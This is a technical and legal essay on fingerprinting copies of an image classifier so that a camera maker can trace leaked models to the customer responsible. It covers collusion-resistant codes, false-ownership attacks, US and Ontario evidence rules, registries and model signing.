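DeepMarks uses a shorter type of code, from *Anti-collusion fingerprinting for multimedia* (2003), designed to identify colluders who average their copies. DeepMarks sets a high threshold for reading a 1, so an averaged copy has a 1 only where every colluder has a 1. The code gives each small group of colluders a different set of shared 1s.

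Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a seven-digit code for seven users. Four of the codes, after correcting an apparent misprint in user 4's, are:

- user 4: 1001011
- user 5: 1011100
- user 6: 1100110
- user 7: 1110001

If users 6 and 7 average their copies, the owner reads 1100000. No other pair gives that result, so the owner can name both. But if any three of these four users collude, the owner reads 1000000 and can't tell which of the four is innocent.

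The 31-digit code in the main tests is designed for up to five colluders. In 10,000 simulated coalitions of each size, Chen and colleagues identified every colluder up to that limit and accused nobody else, with no measurable loss of accuracy. For much larger coalitions, the detection rate settled at 19.35% and false accusations became common. That rate is six in 31, and six is the smallest group that can explain a copy with no 1s left, so the search was probably returning groups of six regardless of who had taken part.

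In another test, each of 30 users received a separate vector instead of a combination of vectors. When colluders average their copies, each one's signal weakens in proportion to the size of the group. A suitable threshold identified all the colluders in a group of three, but with seven, no threshold caught them all without also flagging an innocent user.

A code of 247 digits could protect 10,000 cameras against any pair of colluders, according to the formula in the DeepMarks paper. This is much shorter than 903 bits, but the maker would have to read every digit correctly, whereas Tardos scores can tolerate some errors. The short code also relies on the thief averaging the copies, which is a reasonable guess but something the maker can't control.

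### Tardos codes in a model's answers

DeepMarks needs access to the stolen model's weights. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2023) instead puts a Tardos code in the model's answers to 1,000 images of random noise. As in Leroux and colleagues' method, all copies share these images but learn different labels for them. Each label can be any of the classifier's ten classes, so the code needs ten symbols instead of two, and the paper uses one from *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited* (Skoric and Oosterwijk, 2012).

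In a test of one tracing method, researchers trained 100 copies of a small classifier of handwritten digits and averaged the weights of up to six at a time. The method identified a contributing copy in every test, including 2,500 random combinations of six, and still did so after fine-tuning or heavy pruning. Identifying an unmerged copy took only 18 queries on average. Each copy also had a second mark in its weights, which an owner who later gained access to the weights could use to identify the other contributing copies. The two marks together reduced accuracy from 97.64% to 97.46%.

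These tracing results are excellent, but they provide little evidence about false accusations. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González aimed for a false-accusation rate of one in a million but did not report a measured rate.

### Why merged networks break the marking assumption

Averaging two networks' weights doesn't average their answers. The model with weights 2 and 3 and the one with weights 6 and 1 both multiply their input by 6, but their averaged weights are 4 and 2, so the merged model multiplies it by 8. Similarly, two cameras might both classify a trigger image as "cracked" while the merged model classifies it as "sound".

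In the 2023 tests, the model merged from two colluders' copies gave 4.3% of the triggers a label that neither copy had learned. With six colluders, the figure was 5.6%. After pruning, the figure for two colluders rose to 31.7%. The remaining triggers provided enough evidence to trace the model, partly because all the copies had started from the same random weights. Tracing failed when the copies had different starting weights.

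The problem became much worse in federated learning. In *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing*, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2024) gave 100 data owners differently marked copies of the same small classifier. Each copy learned its own trigger labels with the 2023 method, but the trace missed 497 of 500 random pairs of colluders and all 500 groups of six.

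The likely cause was that very few neurons had learned the triggers, so merging easily disrupted them. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González added dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons (here 20%) during training, forcing the network to spread what it learns across more of them. With dropout, they missed none of the coalitions. The marks in the weights identified every colluder in groups of six, even after pruning.

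The paper gives no final figure for how much marking reduced accuracy. It reports that marking without dropout noticeably reduced accuracy and that dropout seemed to help. As in 2023, the threshold was meant to limit false accusations to one in a million, but no test measured how often they happened.

### BlackCATT: practising the merge during training

Dropout didn't solve the problem in larger networks, according to Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *BlackCATT*. They instead include simulated collusion in the training. The loss for copy j is:

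L = CE(Wⱼ, θⱼ) + 0.1 × Σ min(CE(Wⱼ, θⱼₘ), CE(Wₘ, θⱼₘ))

Here θⱼ is the weights of copy j, and Wⱼ is the set of triggers with the labels assigned to that copy. CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of error that falls as the model assigns higher probability to the correct labels. The sum covers five randomly chosen partners, and θⱼₘ is the average of copy j's weights and partner m's.

The first term trains the copy to give its own labels. For the second term, the training software merges the copy with each partner, compares the merged model's answers with both lists of labels, and counts only the smaller error. This pushes the merged model towards labels that at least one of the two copies has learned, as the marking assumption requires. The software also adjusts the trigger images so that smaller differences between the copies are enough to tell them apart.

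The main tests used 20 copies, 250 triggers and 100 random coalitions. For a network with 100 classes and 70.2% accuracy, Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues traced every tested pair and coalition of five. For a network with ten classes and 87.6% accuracy, they traced every tested pair but only 46% of coalitions of five. They compare accuracy with that of unmarked models in graphs but don't state the difference. Adjusting the triggers five times per training round instead of once made tracing effective sooner but lowered the best accuracy from 70.5% to 69.5%.

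*BlackCATT* also provides the best evidence on false accusations. None occurred when their rate was capped at one in a million. Because so low a rate is hard to measure, the researchers then tried a cap of 10%, using up to 60 copies. They accused an innocent data owner in at most 4.2% of trials when the model had leaked. In a control missing from the PUF-Logit tests, they tested 250 unrelated models and accused someone in 8.4% of cases.

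Both rates are below 10%, which is reassuring but doesn't confirm a rate of one in a million. The formula also limits the risk for each device separately, so with 10,000 cameras the chance of a false accusation could still be as high as 1%. Checking the scores after every query raises that chance further.

In 2023, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González found that they needed fewer queries when they spread the trigger labels almost evenly over the classes, and they used that setting again in 2024. When Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tried it on larger networks, it sometimes led to false accusations against particular data owners, especially after pruning and retraining. This casts doubt on the earlier papers, whose tests could have missed the same problem because they didn't measure false accusations.

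It is also unclear whether the method would work for 10,000 cameras. With 20 copies and five partners per round, 1,500 rounds of training merge each pair nearly 800 times. With 10,000 copies, the same training would merge each pair only about 1.5 times on average, and would never merge many of them. The maker would have to test whether the protection extends to pairs that were never merged in training.

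Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues mention another defence, which is to transform each copy so that merged models perform badly. They reject it because data owners in federated learning need compatible copies. A camera maker does not, so it could, for example, reorder the filters differently in every camera. This would leave each camera's outputs unchanged but make a simple average of two cameras' weights useless. A determined thief could still match up the filters before averaging, or average the cameras' outputs instead.

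### Using a chip's own bits as the code

A maker can't choose the bits that a physical unclonable function (PUF) produces. This rules out the DeepMarks code, which needs an exact pattern. PUF bits look more promising for a Tardos code, which is random, but the owner still has to control how likely each bit is to be 1.

PUF bits could still be enough to trace a copy made by two colluders. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, two cameras agree on about half their bits, which the thief can't change. Each remaining bit must match one camera or the other, so at least one of the two should match about 75% of the copy, while an innocent camera should match about 50%. With 160 bits and a 75% threshold, the chance of flagging a given innocent camera is below one in a billion, and the maker should catch at least one of the two colluding cameras about half the time or better. The PUF on the Zynq-7020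 produces 1,024 bits, so a real chip could supply enough, including extra bits to allow for errors.

A thief who combines copies from three cameras can defeat fingerprints whose bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1. Wherever the three fingerprints differ, one camera's bit differs from the other two. If the thief always picks that bit, each of the three cameras matches the combined copy in about half the positions, as an innocent camera would. Tardos's unequal biases prevent this. Averaging the three sets of weights would instead favour the majority bit and leave the cameras traceable, but a maker shouldn't rely on the thief choosing that easier attack.

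Some PUF bits are naturally biased, but the manufacturing process determines those biases, and a thief could estimate them by measuring enough chips. The maker could also create biased bits from fair ones, for example by reading eight PUF bits as a number from 0 to 255 and recording a 1 if the number is below a secret cut-off. A 903-bit code would then need 7,224 PUF bits, and one flipped PUF bit could change a code bit. Assigning a Tardos code and using the PUF only to encrypt it on the camera would be simpler and more reliable.

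The maker of an inspection camera would still have to put the code in the weights or in the model's answers to trigger images, because five logits can't carry hundreds of bits. A code in either place is unlikely to pass to a student model trained on images of ordinary castings, so a thief who distils the averaged outputs of two cameras would probably escape all of these codes.

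## What a court would need

Suppose the maker tests a rival's camera, recovers a 50-bit string, and finds that it differs in only two bits from the key of camera 4,127, which the maker had licensed to a foundry. The maker sues the foundry in a US federal court for leaking the model. It has to prove five things:

| What the maker must prove | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The tested model is the rival's, and the maker obtained it lawfully | Receipts, a sealed camera, file hashes |
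| A reliable method recovered the mark | Expert testimony, tests on other models |
| Camera 4,127 had that key before the dispute | The enrolment registry, with proof of its date |
| The foundry had camera 4,127 when the model leaked | Delivery and service records |
| The foundry caused the leak | Access logs, messages, payments, witnesses |

Even if the method is reliable and the registry is genuine, a match identifies only the camera, so the last two points need other evidence. The maker could also sue the rival, but that claim would depend mainly on the ownership mark.

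### Obtaining and preserving the rival's model

The maker should buy the rival's camera openly and keep the receipt. If the maker breaks the camera's encryption to read the weights, it may breach the terms of sale or a federal law against bypassing locks on copyrighted works. A civil court might still admit the evidence, but the rival could bring a counterclaim. Once a lawsuit begins, the maker can ask the court to order the rival to hand over the weights, usually under a protective order that limits who may see them.

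The maker also needs a chain of custody, a record of who held an item, when, and what they did with it. Ideally, an independent laboratory would buy two cameras, seal one, and keep the other offline so that the rival couldn't change its software remotely. The laboratory would then copy the second camera's storage and compute a hash of the copy, so that any later change to the copy could be detected. A gap in the record doesn't always keep evidence out of court, but it lets the foundry argue that somebody swapped the model.

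A model behind a query service is harder to preserve because the rival can replace it overnight. The laboratory would have to record every image it sends and every answer it receives, with the times. The maker should also write to the rival and demand that it keep the current version, since US courts can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit.

### Authenticity and reliability

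The Federal Rules of Evidence deal separately with whether evidence is what a party claims it is and whether it is reliable enough to use.

Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a computer's output by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process gives accurate results. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* notes that the threshold is low, because the judge only needs enough evidence to support a finding of authenticity. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify the process in writing instead of testifying. Rule 902(14) allows the same for copied data, so the laboratory could use it to certify that the hash of its copy matches that of the original.

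A certificate under Rule 902(13) would help the maker authenticate its evidence, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, stresses that certification does not establish reliability. Some critics think Rule 901(b)(9) confuses authenticity with reliability by mentioning accuracy at all. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes a warning, in a memo to the committee, that repealing the rule could make simpler machine evidence harder to authenticate.

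Rule 702 governs reliability when an expert testifies. The maker must show that four things are more likely than not:

- The testimony will help the judge or jury.
- It rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- The expert applied those methods reliably to this case.

The maker would almost certainly need an expert, because few jurors could judge for themselves what a match on 48 of 50 bits means. The judge would therefore decide under Rule 702 whether the jury hears about the match.

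### Applying the Daubert factors

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed several factors for judging whether a scientific method is reliable. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), it extended the approach to engineers and other technical experts. A method doesn't have to satisfy every factor.

Judges consider whether a technique can be tested and has been. A device mark is easy to test, but the PUF-Logit tests left out unrelated models, and the BlackCATT tests, which included them, covered at most 60 copies. The maker would also need tests on its own cameras and castings, because success with tiny photographs of cats and lorries is weak evidence that the mark would work in a model that detects cracks in metal.

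Peer review and publication help show that a method is sound in principle. They don't cover the maker's own software or registry, so the maker's expert would have to explain both.

The error rate is likely to cause the most argument, because the foundry will ask for the false accusation rate, which Lyu and colleagues don't report. The maker would have to support its calculated rate with results from control models and an estimate of how often its registry entries are wrong.

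Under *Daubert*, a court also considers whether standards control the technique's use. Published thresholds for proving ownership range from a 20% match in *DeepTracer* to 50% in DAWN, partly because the marks work differently. An expert who chose the threshold after the test could therefore defend almost any result. The maker needs a written procedure that specifies the images, the threshold and the controls before the test.

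General acceptance is probably the maker's weakest point. Researchers broadly accept that a network can carry a mark, but they regularly publish ways to remove or fake one another's marks.

On the present evidence, a judge would have good reason to exclude a PUF-Logit match with a distilled student model. A judge would be much more likely to admit a long key recovered by the maker from nearly unchanged weights, using a procedure the maker had tested on many unrelated models.

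### The proposed rule on AI evidence

A party can avoid Rule 702 by presenting a computer's conclusion without an expert. To close this gap, the Advisory Committee proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's four requirements to such evidence. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the public could comment on the proposal from August 2025 to February 2026, and one objection was that the rule might cover routine evidence such as location data.

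In May 2026 the committee narrowed the proposal from "machine-generated" evidence to evidence produced by artificial intelligence. The new draft would normally require an expert to explain the system, but in exceptional circumstances would let a judge rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee didn't send this version out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

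The project has since lost more momentum. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that panellists at a committee hearing in October struggled to separate AI output from ordinary uses of software. In November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were moving towards shelving the project.

Device marks would raise the same problem of definition. The arithmetic that recovers a DeepMarks key looks like ordinary software, but PUF-Logit's decoder is a neural network, so it would probably count as AI under the draft. The draft's explanatory note says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless other evidence, such as validation studies, shows a low error rate. The maker therefore has another reason to read the sign of each offset directly, since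 its expert could then show the jury the calculation.

The explanatory note is useful even if the rule never takes effect, because the foundry's lawyers could raise the same points under Rule 702. Under the note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) warns that many forensic software companies are reluctant to disclose their methods. A maker that followed Lyu and colleagues' advice to keep its registry internal would face the same difficulty over access. It could ask the judge to let only the foundry's lawyers and experts see the registry, but it couldn't reasonably expect the jury to accept a match that nobody else had checked.

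### Ontario's approach

Ontario may regulate AI evidence sooner. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes a proposal that the province's Civil Rules Committee has submitted to the attorney general. The proposal would require parties to disclose which AI system they used and how its developer trained it. If the other side challenged the authenticity of AI evidence, the judge would exclude the evidence unless the party offering it showed, on the balance of probabilities, that it was more informative than prejudicial.

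The Ontario proposal would also cover AI output in an expert's report, whereas Rule 707 would apply only when no expert testifies. A maker using PUF-Logit's decoder would therefore probably have to disclose more about it in Ontario. The Toronto Lawyers' Association has argued that existing law covers AI evidence. The attorney general had not approved the proposal by mid-November.

Canadian courts can also exclude an expert who is unable or unwilling to be impartial, as the Supreme Court of Canada held in *White Burgess Langille Inman v. Abbott and Haliburton* (2015). Working for the maker wouldn't automatically disqualify an engineer, but an outside expert would be a safer choice in either country.

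### Choosing a test after seeing the model

The maker has a motive to blame someone, and it controls the keys and the test. If it chooses the projection matrix after seeing the rival's weights, it can pick one that extracts any customer's key from those weights.

An honest maker can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose its engineers suspect the foundry and try 50 versions of the test, changing the images or the threshold each time. If each version has an independent 1% chance of falsely matching the foundry's camera, the chance of at least one false match is about 39%. The engineers might then believe they had finally got the test to work.

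Pre-trial disclosure gives the foundry some protection. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *Rule 26 Expert Discovery* (2026) explains that the other side can usually obtain the facts or data that a testifying expert considered, and that courts interpret this broadly. The foundry could ask for the expert's failed tests. But US rules give experts who advise a party without testifying much more protection from disclosure. The maker could have an adviser run all 50 tests and pass only the successful one to its witness.

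### Commitments to the registry and the test

The maker can largely prevent this suspicion by fixing the test before it ships the cameras. A cryptographic commitment lets it do so without publishing the test. The maker combines the secret information with a long random number, computes a hash of the two and publishes the hash with a date. In court it reveals the information and the random number, and anyone can check that they produce the same hash.

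Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, used commitments in an early ownership mark. The owner picks a set of trigger images and wrong labels, trains the model to give those labels, and commits separately to every image and every label. With 100 images, it makes 200 commitments. They have two important properties:

- Hiding means that nobody can learn the secret from the commitment.
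- Binding means that the owner can't replace the secret later.

The random number is needed for hiding. Without it, anyone could hash every possible 30-bit key and find the one that matched.

For device marks, the maker should commit to its clean model, the method and threshold it will use, and every entry in the registry. It can commit to all 10,000 entries by publishing a single hash, the root of a Merkle tree. To build the tree, it hashes each entry with a random number, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until only one hash remains. To prove what the registry recorded for camera 4,127, the maker would reveal that entry, its random number and 14 other hashes from the tree, and keep the other 9,999 entries secret.

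The maker would still have to reveal some secrets in court. Adi and colleagues note that some earlier marks could be used as proof only once, because anyone who knew the key could remove them. The maker has the same problem if all 10,000 cameras use the same trigger images. Adi and colleagues also describe schemes in which the owner answers a series of challenges without revealing the key to the checker. Such a scheme would suit a maker that expects more than one lawsuit, but it would have to work for device marks, which must identify a particular key.

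### False claims made in advance

A commitment proves that the owner chose its test early, but not that the owner chose it honestly. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how a dishonest owner can prepare a test that falsely identifies other people's models as stolen, even models that don't exist yet. Two of the researchers had helped design DAWN, one of the schemes they attacked.

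Their method relies on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. An image that fools one classifier often fools others trained for the same task. The attack works as follows:

1. The dishonest owner trains its own model and several others on suitable data.
2. It alters ordinary images until these models tend to give the wrong answers it wants.
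3. It commits to the images and answers, and gets a timestamp.
4. When a competitor later releases an independent model, the owner shows that this model gives many of the same wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues used 100 images for each test. They took the midpoint between the results for unrelated models and for stolen copies as the normal threshold. For the strict threshold, they used the lowest result from a set of stolen copies. The table gives results for two of the six schemes, where the competitor's model had a different architecture and different training data:

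| Innocent model | Scheme | Normal threshold | Strict threshold | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | Adi and colleagues | 29% | 48% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | DAWN | 38.5% | 76% | 69.3% |
| ImageNet classifier | Adi and colleagues | 23.5% | 32% | 72.6% |
| ImageNet classifier | DAWN | 42.5% | 82% | 87.6% |
| Amazon's face-analysis service | Adi and colleagues | 42.4% | 59% | 68.4% |
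| Amazon's face-analysis service | DAWN | 26% | 45% | 68% |

The false claims beat the normal threshold for all six schemes in every test. They usually, but not always, beat the strict threshold too, so the paper's statement that they always succeed is a little too strong. Preparing the images took 9 to 19 minutes on one GPU, not counting the time to train the models.

There is strong evidence that a timestamp alone isn't enough. Adi and colleagues required that their scheme stop anyone from preparing a key in advance that would claim models they had never seen, but Liu and colleagues prepared such a key. *FIT-Print* (2025) also found that false claims worked against three methods that compare how models respond to test samples. It proposes requiring the responses to match a specified target.

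The attack requires the dishonest owner to have data similar to the competitor's training data. Many outsiders would lack such data for a classifier of metal castings, but the maker has it.

### Extending the attack to a device mark

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on claims of ownership, but a dishonest maker could adapt it to blame a particular camera. The maker would choose 30 trigger images for which most honest models give predictable answers, convert those answers into a 30-bit key, and assign the key to the customer it wanted to accuse. If a rival later released an independently developed model, the test would seem to trace that model to the customer's camera.

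The maker can rule this out by committing to the trigger images first and then deriving every key from a random number that someone else publishes later. It then cannot arrange for the predictable answers to match a chosen customer's key.

A court could also run the test on models it knows are independent. If they also appear to come from the foundry's camera, the test is worthless. Liu and colleagues recommend this kind of check but warn that a dishonest owner with enough access to the court's models could design images that fool the suspect model but not the controls. The court should therefore keep its control models private and limit how often anyone can query them.

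Alternatively, the court could choose the trigger images. But many marks require the maker to train the model to respond to those images before shipping it, so the maker would need an independent body to choose images for every version of its classifier, even if no dispute ever arose.

Competitors have less reliable ways to protect themselves. Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to resist adversarial examples, which cut matching answers from 94.3% to 32.5%. That is still above the normal threshold of 29% for Adi and colleagues' scheme. The model's accuracy also fell, from 86.3% to 83.1%.

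The attack doesn't apply to marks embedded in a model's weights, such as DeepMarks, because the owner doesn't read them from the model's answers to images. Liu and colleagues excluded these marks because they considered them too easy to remove.

An independent examiner could carry out the final test, and a federal judge can appoint one. The examiner would receive the suspect model along with perhaps 19 controls, including a student distilled from an unmarked copy of the maker's classifier. The examiner would run the committed test on all 20 without knowing which model was which, and report every result.

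### Planting a customer's mark

None of these checks would catch a maker that put the foundry's real key into a fresh copy of the classifier and uploaded it anonymously to a file-sharing site, because the registry entry would be genuine and the test would work correctly. A dishonest employee with access to the keys could do the same without the company's knowledge.

A court should therefore consider where the model was found. The maker would find it hard to plant a model inside cameras that a rival makes and sells, but easy to plant one on an anonymous website. A match with a file from such a site is weak evidence against a customer unless something else connects the customer to the upload.

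The Advisory Committee has drafted a procedure for deepfakes that would suit this dispute, but it covers only fabrications by generative AI, so it probably wouldn't apply to a planted device mark. The committee hasn't published the draft for comment. Under the draft, the party alleging a fake would first have to produce enough evidence to support the allegation. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic.

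A better technical defence is a mark that the maker can't reproduce. For example, an independent registrar could add a second 50-bit key to each copy just before the customer receives it, and keep that key secret from the maker. If a stolen copy turned up, the maker's key would identify camera 4,127 and the registrar would check the second key. The maker would have almost no chance of guessing the second key closely enough to match. In a related cryptographic technique, called asymmetric fingerprinting, the seller never sees the buyer's finished copy.

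This would make licensing more complicated. The registrar would have to mark each copy again after a software update, and the foundry would have to trust the registrar. The maker could still copy the finished model while servicing a camera. The second key would also have to go in the weights, so it wouldn't help trace a distilled student model.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) doesn't solve the problem, because the maker's registry holds a copy of every response.

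### Connecting the foundry to the leak

Even after the court accepts that the model came from camera 4,127, the maker still has to prove that the foundry had that camera at the time of the leak. The maker also has to rule out other people who could have copied the model, including its own staff, who had that camera's copy before anyone else.

At this stage, the match is most useful for deciding what to investigate. The maker could look for large transfers of data from the camera, payments from the rival, or an employee who left the foundry to work for the rival. If the leaked model matches a version the camera received in March, the maker can rule out anyone whose access ended before then.

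A carefully written licence could make the case much easier. If the foundry has promised to guard the camera and pay for any leak from it, the maker may not need to prove who copied the model. The maker would sue for breach of contract, using the match and the delivery records as its main evidence.

### Trade-secret law

The maker could also sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law from 2016. The maker would have to show that the model is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily work it out by proper means, and that it took reasonable measures to keep the model secret. Encryption, confidentiality terms and limits on staff access would strengthen the claim, while shipping unprotected weights would weaken it.

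The maker must then prove misappropriation, which generally means that the defendant acquired the secret by improper means, or used or disclosed it without permission while knowing, or having reason to know, of the wrongdoing. Improper means include theft and breach of a duty of secrecy, but the Act expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent development.

Distillation is therefore a difficult case. Copying the weights takes something the maker kept secret, but a thief who trains a student on the camera's answers uses information the camera gives to every customer. The thief could call this reverse engineering. The maker could reasonably reply by citing *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which a federal appeals court held that taking large numbers of publicly available insurance quotes could still misappropriate the database behind them. The maker would be in a stronger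 position if its licence forbade distillation, because it could also sue the customer for breach of contract.

### Civil and criminal standards of proof

In a civil case, the maker has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which is a far higher standard, though US courts don't assign a percentage to it.

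Suppose the match leaves almost no doubt that camera 4,127 was the source, and the other evidence makes it 60% likely that a particular engineer copied the model and 40% likely that a contractor did. That may be enough for a civil judgment against the engineer, but not nearly enough for a conviction. A rarer match wouldn't help, because the doubt is about who used the camera.

Federal law also makes stealing trade secrets a crime. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted knowingly, meant to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended the theft to harm the owner or knew that it would. A device mark is not evidence of any of these.

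A criminal defendant also has a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court limited how far one forensic expert can present another analyst's findings to a jury. The Advisory Committee reports that most lower courts now seem to bar an expert from even relying on an absent analyst's report if the analyst prepared it as evidence for a prosecution. The person who recovered the mark should therefore expect to testify and be cross-examined.

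## What a supply chain would need

A match too weak for a lawsuit can still help the maker decide which cameras to inspect, whose credentials to change and whose updates to suspend. The maker can act on less evidence when a mistake would do an innocent customer little harm. Whatever it does, it needs records that still connect each mark to the correct holder years after the sale.

### How sure the maker should be

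Suppose sending an engineer to inspect a camera costs $500. If the camera is the source, the visit saves the maker $20,000 on average, because it can stop the leak before the thief takes the next version. The maker pays for the visit either way, so an inspection is worthwhile if the camera has more than a 2.5% chance of being the source (500 divided by 20,000).

Cutting off the customer is different. Suppose this saves $100,000 if the customer's camera is the source, but costs $400,000 in lost business and compensation if it isn't. If q is the probability that the camera is the source, cutting off the customer makes sense only if:

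q × 100,000 > (1 − q) × 400,000

That requires q to be above 80%.

The maker that tested 100 rival products, allowing up to ten wrong bits, would fall between these two limits, because each of its 16 or so matches would have about a 31% chance of being right. It should inspect all 16 cameras, which would cost $8,000, and cut nobody off yet. Suppose its engineers find signs of tampering in 60% of source cameras and 5% of innocent ones. A camera with both a match and signs of tampering would then have about an 85% chance of being the source, which is just enough to justify cutting off the customer. Finding no tampering is weaker evidence, because a thief who distilled the model would not have needed to open the camera.

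Changing the cameras' credentials is even cheaper. Venable's *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026), a law firm's advice on leaked source code, repeats GitHub's recommendation to change exposed credentials immediately. The maker could do this for every suspected camera without waiting for a match. It would stop a thief from using an old login to download the next model, but it wouldn't affect the copy the rival already has.

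Suspending updates does more harm the longer it lasts. A foundry that misses a correction to the classifier may ship cracked castings, so the maker should hold back only new features and keep sending safety fixes. The licence should also give the maker the right to inspect and suspend, or the maker may breach its contract with an innocent customer.

The maker can also use the next update to test a suspicion. It could put new device marks in the suspected cameras' copies and wait for the rival's next version. If that version contains one of the new marks, the maker has a second match that doesn't depend on the first. The drawback is that the thief gets another model.

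### Records over a camera's life

A recovered mark leads to a key, and the maker has to get from the key to whoever had the camera when the model leaked. Each stage of the camera's life can break that connection:

| Stage | What the maker must record |
|---|---|
| Manufacture | The chip's number and the camera's serial number |
| Enrolment | The key, and the chip and model copy it belongs to |
| Sale | The customer, the site and the delivery date |
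| Resale | The new holder and the date of transfer |
| Repair | Who had the camera, which parts they replaced, where the old parts went and any new key |
| Model update | The version, the file's hash, its mark and the date the camera confirmed installation |
| Retirement | The date, who took the camera and proof that they erased the model |

The maker should add a dated entry each time and never overwrite an old one. Suppose camera 4,127 has this history:

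| Date | Event | Key | Model version | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Delivery | K1 | 3.0 | Foundry |
| June 2024 | Model update | K1 | 3.1 | Foundry |
| March 2025 | Chip replaced | K2 | 3.1 | Foundry |
| September 2025 | Resale | K2 | 3.1 | Car-parts company |
| February 2026 | Model update | K2 | 3.2 | Car-parts company |

A stolen copy of version 3.2 that contains K2 came from the car-parts company's camera, but a stolen copy of version 3.1 with the same key could have come from either holder. A registry that listed only the current holder would point to the car-parts company, although the foundry had the camera with that key for six months.

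Issuing a new key at resale would remove the doubt. The maker can do this easily if it assigns its codes. If it uses a physical unclonable function (PUF), it can get a new key by reading a different set of oscillators. But it first has to learn about the sale, and a foundry that goes bankrupt may not report where its cameras went. The maker could encourage buyers to register by sending updates only to registered holders. Even so, it should treat the registered holder as the last known holder and ask them what happened to the camera before accusing anyone.

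Retired cameras need the same care. Someone who buys one from a scrap dealer can still distil its model, and the mark will lead to the last registered holder. The maker must also keep a retired camera's key and never reuse it, because a copy made years earlier may still turn up.

### Replaced chips and new model versions

Replacing the chip changes a PUF response but not a mark in the weights. Restoring the model from a backup can change the mark instead. If a technician restores camera 4,127 with a file from camera 4,128, the weights will identify camera 4,128, but the output offsets will still identify camera 4,127. The camera can catch this mistake by comparing the file's hash with the one the maker issued for its chip.

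The old chip still produces its old response. If a workshop fits it to another camera, K1 goes to a new holder, so the maker has to enrol that camera again or make sure the workshop destroys the chip.

A model update replaces the weights along with any mark in them, so the maker has to mark the new version for every camera. Doing so with Leroux and colleagues' 30-bit method could take five and a half days per release. PUF-Logit's offsets still apply after an update because the camera adds them when it runs the model. But if the new version has a sixth class, it also has a sixth logit, so the registry needs a longer key.

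The maker must also keep a clean copy of every version it has shipped. If it compared a student of version 3.0 with version 3.1, the differences would include the update's changes as well as PUF-Logit's offsets.

It is usually better to keep the same key for the same holder across versions. A customer with differently marked copies of two similar versions could average them and weaken both marks, just as someone with two cameras could. A maker that changes a holder's key to test a suspicion takes this risk.

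### Shared devices

A single licensed holder can include many people. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was investigating a claim of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had limited to about 40 companies. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. Anthropic hosted that model itself, but a customer's staff and contractors can share a camera just as easily. To narrow a match further, the customer would need individual logins and a log of who used them.

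Sometimes one processor runs the model for several production lines, or even several companies, and marks all their outputs with the same key. The maker could instead give each company its own marked copy, or have the processor switch keys depending on who is logged in.

A foundry's data system may also collect scores from 20 cameras in one place. A student trained on all of them learns a blend of 20 keys, as if the cameras' owners had colluded. The maker could give all the cameras at a site some shared bits, which survive the blending. If 30 bits identify the site, and the maker has 400 customers and accepts up to three wrong bits, an unrelated model will match some site at most about 0.2% of the time. Other bits can still identify the camera if the thief uses only one.

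### What a signature on a model file proves

An honest buyer needs to know that a model came from its stated producer and that nobody has changed it since. A digital signature can show both. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation, and CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, explains the procedure:

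1. The producer computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights and settings.
2. It puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only it has.
4. The buyer checks the signature with the matching public key.
5. The buyer computes the hashes again from the files it received and compares them with the manifest.

If even one weight has changed, the hashes differ and the check fails. Some large companies already sign their models. Nvidia signs each version in the OpenSSF format, and IBM's *Signature verification* gives users a command that also checks the signer's identity.

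A producer that signs everything with one private key has to guard that key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends instead a certificate tied to the signer's login and valid only long enough to sign one model. A public log records the signature and certificate, so a company can notice if a rogue employee signs a model in its name.

Device marks make signing more work. Ten thousand differently marked copies have 10,000 different hashes, so the maker has to sign each copy after marking it. If an unchanged copy appears on a file-sharing site, the maker can look up its hash and identify the camera it came from without reading the mark, but this fails if the thief has altered even one weight.

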